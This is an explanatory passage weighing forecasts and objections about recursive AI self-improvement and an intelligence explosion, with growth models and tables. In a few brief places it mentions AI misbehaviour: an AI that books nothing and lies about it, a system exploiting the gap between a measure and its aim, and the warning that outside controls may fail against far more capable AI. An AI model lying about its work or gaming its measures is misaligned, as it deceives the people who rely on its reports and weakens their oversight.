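Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI can take over. It happens almost entirely on computers, and many of its results are easy to measure. AI companies have detailed records of how their staff work, and the first to automate research would gain a large advantage over its rivals. To estimate timing roughly, Chan and colleagues use the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months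 since 2024. If the faster trend continues, AI will be completing research projects of several months by mid-2028. But the premise requires AI to do all of a researcher's job, and an AI could complete many long projects and still be unable to do some part of that job.

Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers a company could run with its computing power. OpenAI has enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, each day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, each doing a day's work every day. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, frontier companies now employ thousands of human researchers.

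This calculation assumes that an expert AI researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models. It also assumes that all of OpenAI's chips for running models would be available, though many are busy serving customers. Forethought considered a much less favourable case, in which the first AI to match human researchers needs thousands of seconds of computation to do as much as an expert does in one second of thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. That would mostly delay an explosion rather than rule it out, because running a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year. Chan and colleagues cite prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the ability, though cheaper hardware accounts for some of this.

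Forethought guessed that such a workforce might cut the doubling time of AI software from six months to one or two. Chan and colleagues argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, so a much larger workforce should speed it up. Adding researchers may help less than losing them hurts, because a company that loses most of its researchers has to drop good projects, while one that gains millions may have to start on worse ones. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to believe that the extra labour would have no effect.

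A larger workforce could speed up research once. The third premise is that faster research would then enlarge and improve the workforce, which would speed up research again. If researchers halve the computation that an AI needs, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that at today's pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold over months or years. Research can also make each copy better at its job by giving it abilities that earlier systems lacked.

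The usual models measure only efficiency, or treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the second assumption has the awkward implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If numbers can't replace talent in this way, millions of mediocre automated researchers are worth less than the models imply, but improvements in ability are worth more, so the objection doesn't clearly favour either side. Ord points out that a model based on efficiency alone describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

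### When each gain pays for the next

Ideas for improving software get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The last premise allows for this, although people often treat the growing difficulty as a refutation of the explosion. Forethought illustrates the point with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months its owner can run two copies on the same chips.

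Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, and the one after that takes 18. Two copies need three months to write six papers, and four copies need four and a half months to write 18. The workforce doubles each time, but the work triples, so progress slows. Now suppose the next doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the last. Two copies finish the three papers in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as much time as the one before. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

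Economists summarise this with the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Let S be the level of software and E the total research effort so far. The standard model assumes that S grows in proportion to E to the power r. The time each doubling takes then follows in four steps:

1. To double S, researchers must multiply E by 2^(1/r).
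2. The same is true of the next doubling, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last one did.
3. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the amount of effort per month is proportional to S. After a doubling, it is twice as large.
4. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

When r is 1, this multiplier is also 1, and every doubling takes the same time. Each doubling takes less time than the last when r is above 1, and more time when r is below 1. In this model, the elasticity that Cunningham and colleagues use to test for acceleration equals 2 − 1/r, so it is above 1 exactly when r is above 1.

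If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes about 7.1 months at r = 0.8, 5.3 months at r = 1.2 and 4.2 months at r = 2. The table gives the total months needed to reach various levels.

| Total efficiency gain | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 times | 13.1 | 12 | 11.3 | 10.2 |
| 16 times | 31.7 | 24 | 20.4 | 15.4 |
| 64 times | 58 | 36 | 27.5 | 17.9 |
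| 1,024 times | 148 | 60 | 37.7 | 19.8 |
| No limit | Never | Never | 55 | 20.5 |

The second doubling arrives within three months of the same date in every column. By the tenth doubling, the columns for r = 0.8 and r = 2 are more than ten years apart. A small error in measuring r could therefore make little difference in the first year but an enormous difference after that.

A fizzle can also be fast if it starts fast. Forethought worked out a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought compared this very roughly with the present yearly gain from better software and more hardware combined. The 30-fold gain would come when AI could already do all of its own research.

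The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers working at once do twice as much. Chan and colleagues relax this assumption by adding a second quantity, λ (lambda). Doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2^λ, so each doubling of software takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. The paper uses a first doubling of 4.5 months and sets both r and λ at about 1.4, the averages from past research in three areas of AI. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

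A λ of 1.4 is strange, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6. Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated effort among the things that would hold automated research back, and in the growth model Ord describes, λ is at most 1. If λ is set to 1 and r stays the same, progress becomes ten times faster after about 23 months, which is slower but still extremely fast by ordinary standards.

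Because r describes how software responds to research of any kind, economists can estimate it before AI does all the research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* sets out the usual method, which compares growth in the quality of algorithms with growth in the research that went into them. If quality has grown faster, r is above 1, and the loop should accelerate once AI does the research. Most central estimates are above 1 but very uncertain, and they come from years when companies were also buying far more chips.

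### Why growth would not reach infinity

The bottom row of the table is an artefact of the mathematics, like the infinitely many doublings that fitted into 24 months in the earlier comparison of laboratories. The formula assumes that there is always another doubling to find and that researchers can use each one immediately.

At r = 2, the sixteenth doubling takes about one day and the fortieth about 21 seconds. No one could design, train and test a new system in 21 seconds. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the theoretical top speed at about one doubling of effective compute a day, roughly 100 times the recent pace. The r = 2 column is therefore unrealistic beyond about the sixteenth doubling. By then, however, software is already 65,000 times as efficient as at the start, and the impossibility of infinite growth does not rule out that earlier growth.

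Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. He illustrates its importance with a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computer speeds were then doubling about every two years. If AI took over the work behind that trend, each doubling in computer speed would also double the speed of the researchers. The first doubling would take two years, the next one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so computer speed would become infinite after four years.

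Ord proves that capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Cycles of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on shrink quickly enough, because they add up to two years. Cycles of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on do not, because their total grows without limit, so even an enormous gain in every cycle would never produce infinite capability in a finite time. Real generation times almost certainly have a minimum. An AI might redesign the software tools around itself in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a new method of making chips can take decades.

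Improvements would also eventually run out. Forethought estimates that software could become about a trillion times as efficient, which is 40 doublings. Training the first AI to match top human experts might take 10^29 operations, while a human brain uses about 10^24 in learning, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a gain of 100,000 times. Forethought then guesses that software could improve by another 10 million times beyond the brain. That guess is highly speculative, and Ord lists several reasons progress might stop much earlier. Neural networks may have a lower ceiling than other methods, training data may lack information that some skills need, or the first AI to run the process may have flaws that its successors can't overcome.

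These limits suggest that an explosion could speed up and then fade. Ord describes four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows at a steady percentage rate.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens each cycle, so the growth rate rises.
3. The cycle reaches its minimum length. Growth continues at a steady rate again, but a much higher one.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows towards nothing.

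Only the second phase is a phase change in the sense used here. It could end after a few doublings or after many, and an observer in the middle of it couldn't tell which. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This acceleration doesn't show that growth is heading for infinity, or how long it will last. The third phase could be alarming even without further acceleration. If AI made research permanently ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress.

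*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a number that serves the same purpose as Yudkowsky's k. This number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements amplify each other from one cycle to the next when the number is above 1, and their effects weaken when it is below 1. The number can rise above 1 and later fall back as research becomes more difficult. It doesn't pass 1 at any particular level of AI ability, so a highly capable model would not by itself show that the process had begun. Companies that learn from one another's improvements can form a self-amplifying group even when no single company could keep the process going alone.

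### Chip design and chip production

If software research stalled on a fixed stock of chips, AI could still help make better chips, and more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two slower loops. In the first, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA (which designs chips), TSMC (which makes them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print them). In the second, AI and robots build and run the factories, and do the mining and transport that supply them. Each loop would give AI more computing power, which it could use to improve the next round of chips or robots.

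| Loop | Main delay in each cycle | Chance that it accelerates alone | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | About 65% | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | 10^5 times |

The chances are Forethought's rough judgements about what happens once AI has automated the work, and they leave out regulation and war. The slower loops have better odds because their returns look higher. In the past, doubling all the effort put into hardware research led to about five doublings of the computation that a dollar buys. That effort includes laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, so the return to thinking alone is lower. Forethought still expects it to exceed one doubling. In production, if robots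 can build robots and factories, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in their design makes growth accelerate. Scarce raw materials could weaken this effect, though better technology has usually made up for scarcity.

Forethought expects the loops to start in the order shown. Software companies already have the data they need to automate their own work, and they can test the results on a computer. Chip technology would come later because much of the knowledge passes from experienced staff to apprentices, and testing new ideas requires physical experiments. Factory work would come last because it depends on advanced robots. Earlier loops would keep running as later ones joined them. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% with the software and chip technology loops together, and about 90% with all three.

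This makes other kinds of explosion possible. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an explosion begins only when AI can expand chip production as well as improve software and chip design. Progress at first is no faster than it was between 2020 and 2024, but it gradually accelerates until effective compute doubles in months or less. In another scenario, software rapidly becomes about a thousand times better before its progress slows, and a second acceleration comes later from chips. Someone who saw the first acceleration fade might wrongly conclude that the danger had passed.

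The slower routes would also involve more countries. A software explosion would probably start in the United States and favour whoever owned the best algorithms and the most chips. An explosion that needed new chip technology would also depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. One that needed many new factories might give China and the Gulf states an advantage.

### Weak loops that are strong together

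In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) worked out when such loops together produce an explosion. Earlier economists had reduced Good's argument to one equation with one number for the strength of the feedback. The NBER model is a network in which research in one part of the economy can make research in other parts more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more AI. Higher output also pays for more research and computing power.

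A simplified example shows how the loops combine. Suppose a lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually leads to 0.5% more AI labour through better software, 0.4% more through better chips, and 0.2% more because a richer economy buys more chips. Each loop returns less than the 1% that went in, so none could keep growth accelerating alone. Together they return 1.1%, which is enough to do so. Evidence that r is below 1 for software would therefore rule out an explosion from software alone, but not one that also used chips and money.

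The model in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and two other economists, depends on the share of income that goes to workers, how quickly research gets harder in each field, and the share of tasks that AI has automated. Using historical data, they find that growth becomes explosive if AI automates 13% of tasks in every part of the economy. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services, because hardware research has had unusually high returns. In another calculation, the model reaches infinity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere.

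The 13% threshold does not mean that the world is close to an explosion. It rests on an assumption, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, that doubling the output of automated tasks raises total output by the same percentage each time. Under this assumption, tasks that only people can do never become a bottleneck, however scarce human labour becomes compared with AI. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important in reality. They show that growth can still be explosive with bottlenecks if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, but that is much harder than automating 13% of tasks once. They also note that growth just above the threshold could take many decades to become dramatic.

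The model is most useful for showing that the loops need to be judged together. Its dates are much less reliable because they depend on historical returns continuing at growth rates no economy has ever experienced.

### The obstacles that supporters accept

Chan and colleagues name four things that could slow or stop the process: the growing difficulty of research, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that simply take time. They think the returns to research are probably high enough to keep the process going, and they call the evidence on computing power mixed.

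On data, they expect that by about 2028 the internet will not supply enough text to support even today's pace. People may also be unable to provide useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers already avoids this problem in mathematics and programming. The same method should work for AI research, because an AI can change a training program, run it and measure whether the result is better.

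Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and it is unclear how much AI could shorten that. A company could repeatedly improve one model through post-training instead of starting again each time. More efficient training would also let it reach a given level of ability sooner, but the company might instead use the efficiency gains to train a more capable model for just as long.

The case is weakest on tasks that are hard to automate. Chan and colleagues rely on the NBER result that an explosion could happen despite these bottlenecks if automation is fast enough. But they acknowledge that no one has the data to say which research tasks will remain difficult for AI or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

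## The cases for a limited speed-up and for lasting human involvement

Even a few tasks that AI cannot do may hold back the rest of research. Amdahl's law gives a way to work out by how much. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the underlying point in 1967 about machines with several processors. The processors can share some of a calculation, but the rest takes as long as it always did. Let p be the share of the original working time that a faster method takes over, and s the number of times faster that method is. Then:

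speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project used to take 100 days. AI now does 90 days' worth of the work 100 times as fast, so that part takes 0.9 days. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the whole project takes 10.9 days, about 9 times as fast as before. Even if the AI worked instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the speed-up can never exceed tenfold.

| Share of the work automated (p) | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instant |
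|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

Once AI is fast, making it faster adds little unless people's share of the work is very small. If 90% of the work is automated, going from 100 times human speed to infinite speed raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 times to 10 times.

Some sceptics conclude that automation will speed research up and then meet a limit of this kind. Others expect that new work only people can do will keep appearing. These are the Amdahl's law and expanding pie models from the CSET report, and a person can accept either one without the other.

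### Whether the ceiling can rise

The usual reply to Amdahl's law is that p, the automated share of the work, rises as AI improves. If each generation of AI halves the human share, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the ceiling on the speed-up rises from 10 to 20 to 40 times. An argument for a limited speed-up therefore can't assume that today's human share is permanent. But the halving may not continue, because the remaining tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate. A company could automate 97% of its research in three years and take another ten to automate the last 3%.

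The formula also assumes that every project needs the same amount of human work. A company with very cheap automated labour might waste some of it to reduce that human work. Instead of asking an experienced researcher which two of fifty ideas are worth testing, it could test all fifty. That makes sense for small experiments, but few companies could afford fifty large training runs. The limit is therefore less strict for research that needs little computation.

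In other respects, the formula overstates the speed-up, because it leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work and assumes that they put all the time they save into the remaining tasks. Still, a laboratory that never got past 90% automation could do nine years of research in one. Under Amdahl's law, research can't keep accelerating forever while people do a fixed share of the work, but it could still bring changes that most people would find extremely fast.

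### A loop that may be too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who forecast the fall in solar power prices, is usually optimistic about technology. But in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he argued that, on current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

In Yudkowsky's reactor, a k of 1 keeps the reaction going. Naam's estimate puts the k of AI research between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, an advance of 1 unit leads to another 0.2, then 0.04, then 0.008, and the total never passes 1.25. The loop adds up to a quarter to each advance, but something outside the loop has to keep supplying the advances.

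Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reduces Naam's case to four points:

- OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short stretches of the research process.
- Each increase in AI capability should speed up research by less than the last.
- Faster progress will take exponentially more computing power and money.
- The rate of AI progress shows no sign yet of accelerating.

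Naam adds that companies may need better AI just to maintain their present pace. If research gets harder every year, some of AI's help only offsets the added difficulty. A laboratory could then depend on AI for most of its work and still progress no faster than it did with people alone.

His evidence on the first point compares benchmarks with real work. METR measures time horizons on tasks that a computer can mark. Forecasters extend its results to newer models using ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks. For the best models on 1 September 2026, this method gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's internal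 horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

Naam's critics have raised three objections: ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the tasks may be impossible. The third could matter a good deal. If a fifth of the requests that staff give to a model were impossible, a perfect model would only just reach 80%, and a slightly worse one would appear to have a very short horizon. This could explain much of the gap in level, but it would not easily explain slow growth unless the share of impossible requests were also rising.

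The claim that progress is not accelerating has weakened since September. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR found an acceleration and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that progress had sped up, although each unit of progress cost more than the one before. Their finding supports Naam's point about cost but contradicts the one about pace.

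A more basic reply is that both camps expect a weak loop while people still do an essential part of the research. Naam applies his conclusion to fully autonomous research too, but any estimate from current data depends on an assumption about how the loop will change when people no longer do that part. Chan and colleagues modelled research after full automation and estimated returns of about 1.4, well above the break-even point of 1. So Naam's estimate is a good reason to doubt that an explosion has begun, but a much weaker reason to doubt that full automation would start one. He accepts that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with almost any other technology.

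Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also disputes the idea that a huge automated workforce would make up for weak individual researchers. He doubts that many AI agents working in parallel bring dramatic gains. If he is right, the acceleration in the model by Chan and colleagues would be slower, but it would continue as long as r stayed above 1.

### Missing abilities and the burden of proof

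Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued with Tamay Besiroglu that AI able to do most human work could plausibly make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. But he expects such AI to take a long time to arrive, and he doubts that software research alone could produce it. He explained his reasons in *The Case for Multi-Decade AI Timelines*, a 2025 essay for Epoch AI.

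One of his reasons is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Skills that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years, such as seeing and moving, feel easy to people but are hard for machines. Skills that people acquired recently, such as algebra, feel hard to people but are easier for machines. Impressive results in mathematics and programming may therefore be weak evidence of how close AI is to doing a whole job. Another reason is that AI research depends on experiments, which run on chips, so a shortage of chips would soon hold back extra automated researchers. Erdil and Matthew Barnett have also argued that research jobs require so many different skills that AI will probably automate a wide range of more routine jobs first.

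Moravec's paradox is a weaker argument about AI researchers than about plumbers, because AI researchers work at computers and rely heavily on mathematics and code. Since Erdil wrote, AI has gone from solving textbook problems to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses this example to argue that AI will make similar progress in AI research. The paradox still has some force for abilities that people rarely notice they have, such as keeping sight of a goal through months of interruptions. Erdil's point about experiments is more serious, because it would apply even to AI systems that had every human ability.

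In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that we would need unusually good evidence to believe that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, because the claim is extraordinary. He gives several reasons for doubting it. Good ideas become harder to find, one slow part of a process can hold back all the others, and physical limits eventually stop any form of growth. Intelligence also seems to grow more slowly than the resources that go into it. Chess programs, for example, gain a roughly constant number of rating points each time their computing power doubles.

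He then examines the main arguments on the other side and finds them too weak. Chalmers's proportionality thesis might hold for designers slightly more intelligent than people, but that gives little reason to expect it to hold through many further generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), suggested ways in which a young AI might improve quickly, such as reading everything on the internet, which an AI can do only once.

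The growing difficulty of finding ideas is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seems. The standard example is computer chips. Between the early 1970s and 2014, the number of researchers needed to keep doubling chip density about every two years rose about 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Over the same period, density doubled about 21 times. That fits Forethought's high estimate of the returns to hardware research, so the example is compatible with an explosion.

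The chess argument depends on the choice of scale. A lead of 400 rating points means odds of about 10 to 1 against the other player, and a lead of 800 means about 100 to 1. If a program keeps gaining 400 points at a time, its rating rises steadily, but its odds against its original version grow exponentially. No one knows which scale is right for intelligence, so neither side can conclude much from the shape of such a curve. Naam's argument that impressive AI scores conceal sharply diminishing returns has the same problem.

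Nathan Lambert makes a related argument about complexity in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He accepts that AI is getting much better at each of the narrow tasks involved in making a leading model, but expects a "complexity brake", a term from Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, to offset much of the gain as the whole system gets harder to improve. Allen's evidence included the number of patents per person, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence because patent counts depend on the law and on what companies choose to patent, and the inventors of 1900 could not use their inventions to make themselves cleverer. Lambert's own experience of training models is better evidence, and it bears on whether AI can manage a whole project as well as its parts.

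These replies do not meet Thorstad's demand for evidence. He disputes the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Supporters rely on estimates from a few decades of research, and none of these estimates shows that returns would stay high through 20 or 30 more doublings. Many supporters now defend a shorter acceleration, which requires much less evidence.

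### Work that appears as AI improves

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the second position its best-known form. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they use "normal" to reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. The word does not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

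Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* partly about where progress comes from, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains. In *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from research and practical use informing each other over decades, so a laboratory that improved its models in private would miss much of what makes them better.

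Both men now give more attention to recursive self-improvement than they once did. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, and that recursive self-improvement could be one. He was not especially worried about it, because he thinks nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

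Narayanan gave his reasons in a note in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI could do. He wrote that automating research tasks does not imply faster progress, and that faster progress does not imply recursive self-improvement or an explosion. His precedent is software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code for many teams. Those teams still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. A year before the note, many people expected that output would soar and engineers would become unnecessary once AI wrote that much of the code.

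Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that someone understands well enough to specify as a task, and people to do what he calls the interstitial work, which is hard to define but essential. An example might be noticing that two teams' results cannot both be right, or that a test no longer measures what the company cares about. Such work does not appear on a list of tasks until somebody sees the need for it. On this view, AI could automate 100% of the tasks on today's list without removing the human bottleneck.

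The software precedent is suggestive, but it covers only about a year, and the AI systems involved could not yet run long projects on their own. Narayanan himself says it guarantees nothing. The more important reply is that AI might learn to do the interstitial work too. The joint article in Asterisk makes this argument in a form that both camps accept. When today's AI takes over a task, the people who did it can usually move to another one. Strong AGI would learn and adapt at least as well as the best people, so it would also be better than those workers at moving to new work, and would take over new tasks as they appeared.

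This reply succeeds if strong AGI can be built in a laboratory, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. They regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, so they think building it would require long interaction with the real world, which would limit how fast it could be developed. The AI Futures Project rejects the idea that AI progress has strict speed limits of this kind.

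The AI Futures team's argument seems more convincing for AI research itself, since a company can run most of its experiments in its own data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is much stronger for medicine, law or diplomacy, where models would have to learn from practice outside the company.

Narayanan also makes an argument that does not depend on any weakness in AI. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. He calls this the production-progress paradox. Scientists can see their output immediately but can judge progress only in retrospect, so they end up pursuing output rather than progress. AI could make this worse, because researchers everywhere use the same few models and may converge on the same ideas.

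AI research is partly protected from the paradox because companies can measure how well a new method works within days or weeks. But a method that produces measurable gains can still lead to a dead end. A thousand automated researchers with the same training might all improve the current method and never consider replacing it. Training models differently, or combining models from several companies, would reduce this problem. No one knows whether it would restore the variety of a human research community. Narayanan thinks it is too early to tell whether companies that rely on AI for research will suffer.

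### Projects that are more than their tasks

Steve Newman, a software engineer who helped create what became Google Docs, reaches a similar conclusion from experience. In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, published in Second Thoughts, he argues that a large project doesn't divide neatly into pieces. An engineer who finishes one piece also understands the problem a little better, and twenty such small lessons may lead the team to rethink its whole approach. If a separate AI agent does each piece and then forgets it, nobody accumulates the lessons.

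Newman compares two of his own projects. He and two friends built the first version of Google Docs in four months, about one person-year of work. It was technically difficult, but they could keep the entire system in their heads and fix problems as they arose. His next company, Scalyr, needed about 100 person-years to build a system that analysed huge volumes of computer logs. Midway through, Scalyr lost its largest customer and struggled to find new ones. After months of discussion, the team realised that its real advantage was the ability to process large amounts of data quickly and cheaply, which it had treated as a minor detail. The team then spent several years rebuilding the product around that ability, work that no list of tasks drawn up at the start would have included.

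Newman says the habits that helped him on the small project would often have hindered him on the large one. Large projects depend much more on finding the relevant details in a mass of information, learning continuously, and noticing which of one's methods are failing. He therefore rejects the common idea that an AI able to manage a month-long project would soon manage projects of any length by applying the same skills repeatedly. He thinks AI will have automated software engineering only when it can lead projects of 100 person-years.

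A language-model researcher commented on the essay that AI research may be easier to automate than software engineering. The researcher's typical project took three or four months, and even major ones rarely took more than nine. Two or three people working for three to six months put in roughly 1,000 to 3,000 hours, compared with about 200,000 hours for 100 person-years. The table shows how many times AI's time horizon would have to double to reach each, starting from the two figures in Naam's comparison.

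| Project | Doublings from the benchmark horizon (26.7 hours) | Doublings from OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| A research project of 1,000–3,000 hours | 5–7 | 12–14 |
| Newman's 100 person-years | 13 | 20 |

The reader's reply works for single research projects, but less well for building a frontier model, which combines the results of many. Second Thoughts quotes Lambert as saying that post-training had two or three separate stages when ChatGPT came out, and that one or two people could manage parts of it that now occupy whole teams. Lambert had gone from ordinary research to something like a technical lead's job, working on whatever part of the project was most at risk. A person would still have to do that job even if an AI could complete any single experiment.

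Newman doesn't claim that people will always be necessary, and his argument would be weaker if he did. The forgetting he describes is a feature of present systems, and an AI that kept what it learned from one task to the next would avoid much of the difficulty. He also accepts that an unexpected breakthrough could bring automation sooner. His best point is that success at month-long projects would not show that AI was ready to run all of a laboratory's research.

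### What the "self" is

Eryk Salvaggio, whose November 2026 article criticised the secrecy around METR's assessment, asks what the "self" is in recursive self-improvement. Besides a model that changes itself, the loop needs something to judge whether each change is an improvement. Salvaggio quotes a technical paper that calls every such loop "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment".

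In mathematics and programming, the signal can be a computer's check that an answer is right. This explains much of AI's recent progress in those fields, but Salvaggio does not think that progress means models are getting better at everything else they would need to improve themselves. Something must also revise the signal when it stops being useful. If people do that, the "self" that improves still includes them as well as the model.

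Salvaggio expects that if nobody does it, the process will resemble a microphone placed too close to its own loudspeaker, with the same sound repeating until only noise is left. Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to choose the same tasks and repeat the same mistakes. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers, and the researchers who had written those papers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering, but they responded poorly to feedback and persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use the same experiment as evidence of a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They plan to repeat it with newer models.

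Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI research does have good signals. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen. They could also measure how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves, or test whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Patel adds that gains on one measure tend to carry over to others. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating text and images.

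One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objects that defining a good measure is most of the work. A measure makes a vague aim precise, and a system under pressure to score well will exploit any difference between the measure and the aim. Patel answers partly with a study he funded, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better synthetic text. Machine learning researchers can improve both without expertise in other fields, so an AI that could do their job might supply its own data.

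Patel's reply is convincing for pretraining, where the measure is simple and has worked for years. It is less convincing for abilities that people recognise but can't yet score, such as choosing a fruitful question. His list of possible measures also illustrates Salvaggio's point, since a person thought of each of them. An AI might learn to invent and revise its own measures, but it would need a way to tell whether a new measure was better than the old one. Salvaggio has identified a job that full automation must include, but hasn't shown that AI can't learn to do it.

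### What sceptics and supporters agree on

*AI 2027* accepts much of the sceptics' account of the near future. According to the joint article in Asterisk, before strong AGI, automating one part of AI research will move the bottleneck to another part, and research as a whole will speed up, but not dramatically. AI will function mostly as a tool, and industries will hand work over slowly, as they come to trust it and build what they need to use it. This is close to Amdahl's law with a slowly rising p.

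Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the *AI 2027* team that AI might still fail to book flights reliably in 2029, because a system can do well on average and very badly at its worst. A human travel agent may book an inconvenient flight to Paris but won't book one to London by mistake, or book nothing and lie about it. An AI that might do either is unsuitable for work that needs very high reliability. The *AI 2027* team expects developers to fix these faults within about ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

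The two camps agree more about safety than their forecasts suggest. Both say that no one has solved the problem of making AI reliably behave as people intend, and that companies should treat every system as possibly misaligned. Neither would let current AI control a data centre, a technology company or nuclear weapons. For future AI, Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in controls outside the model, such as limits on what it can do, while *AI 2027* expects those controls to fail against AI far more capable than people.

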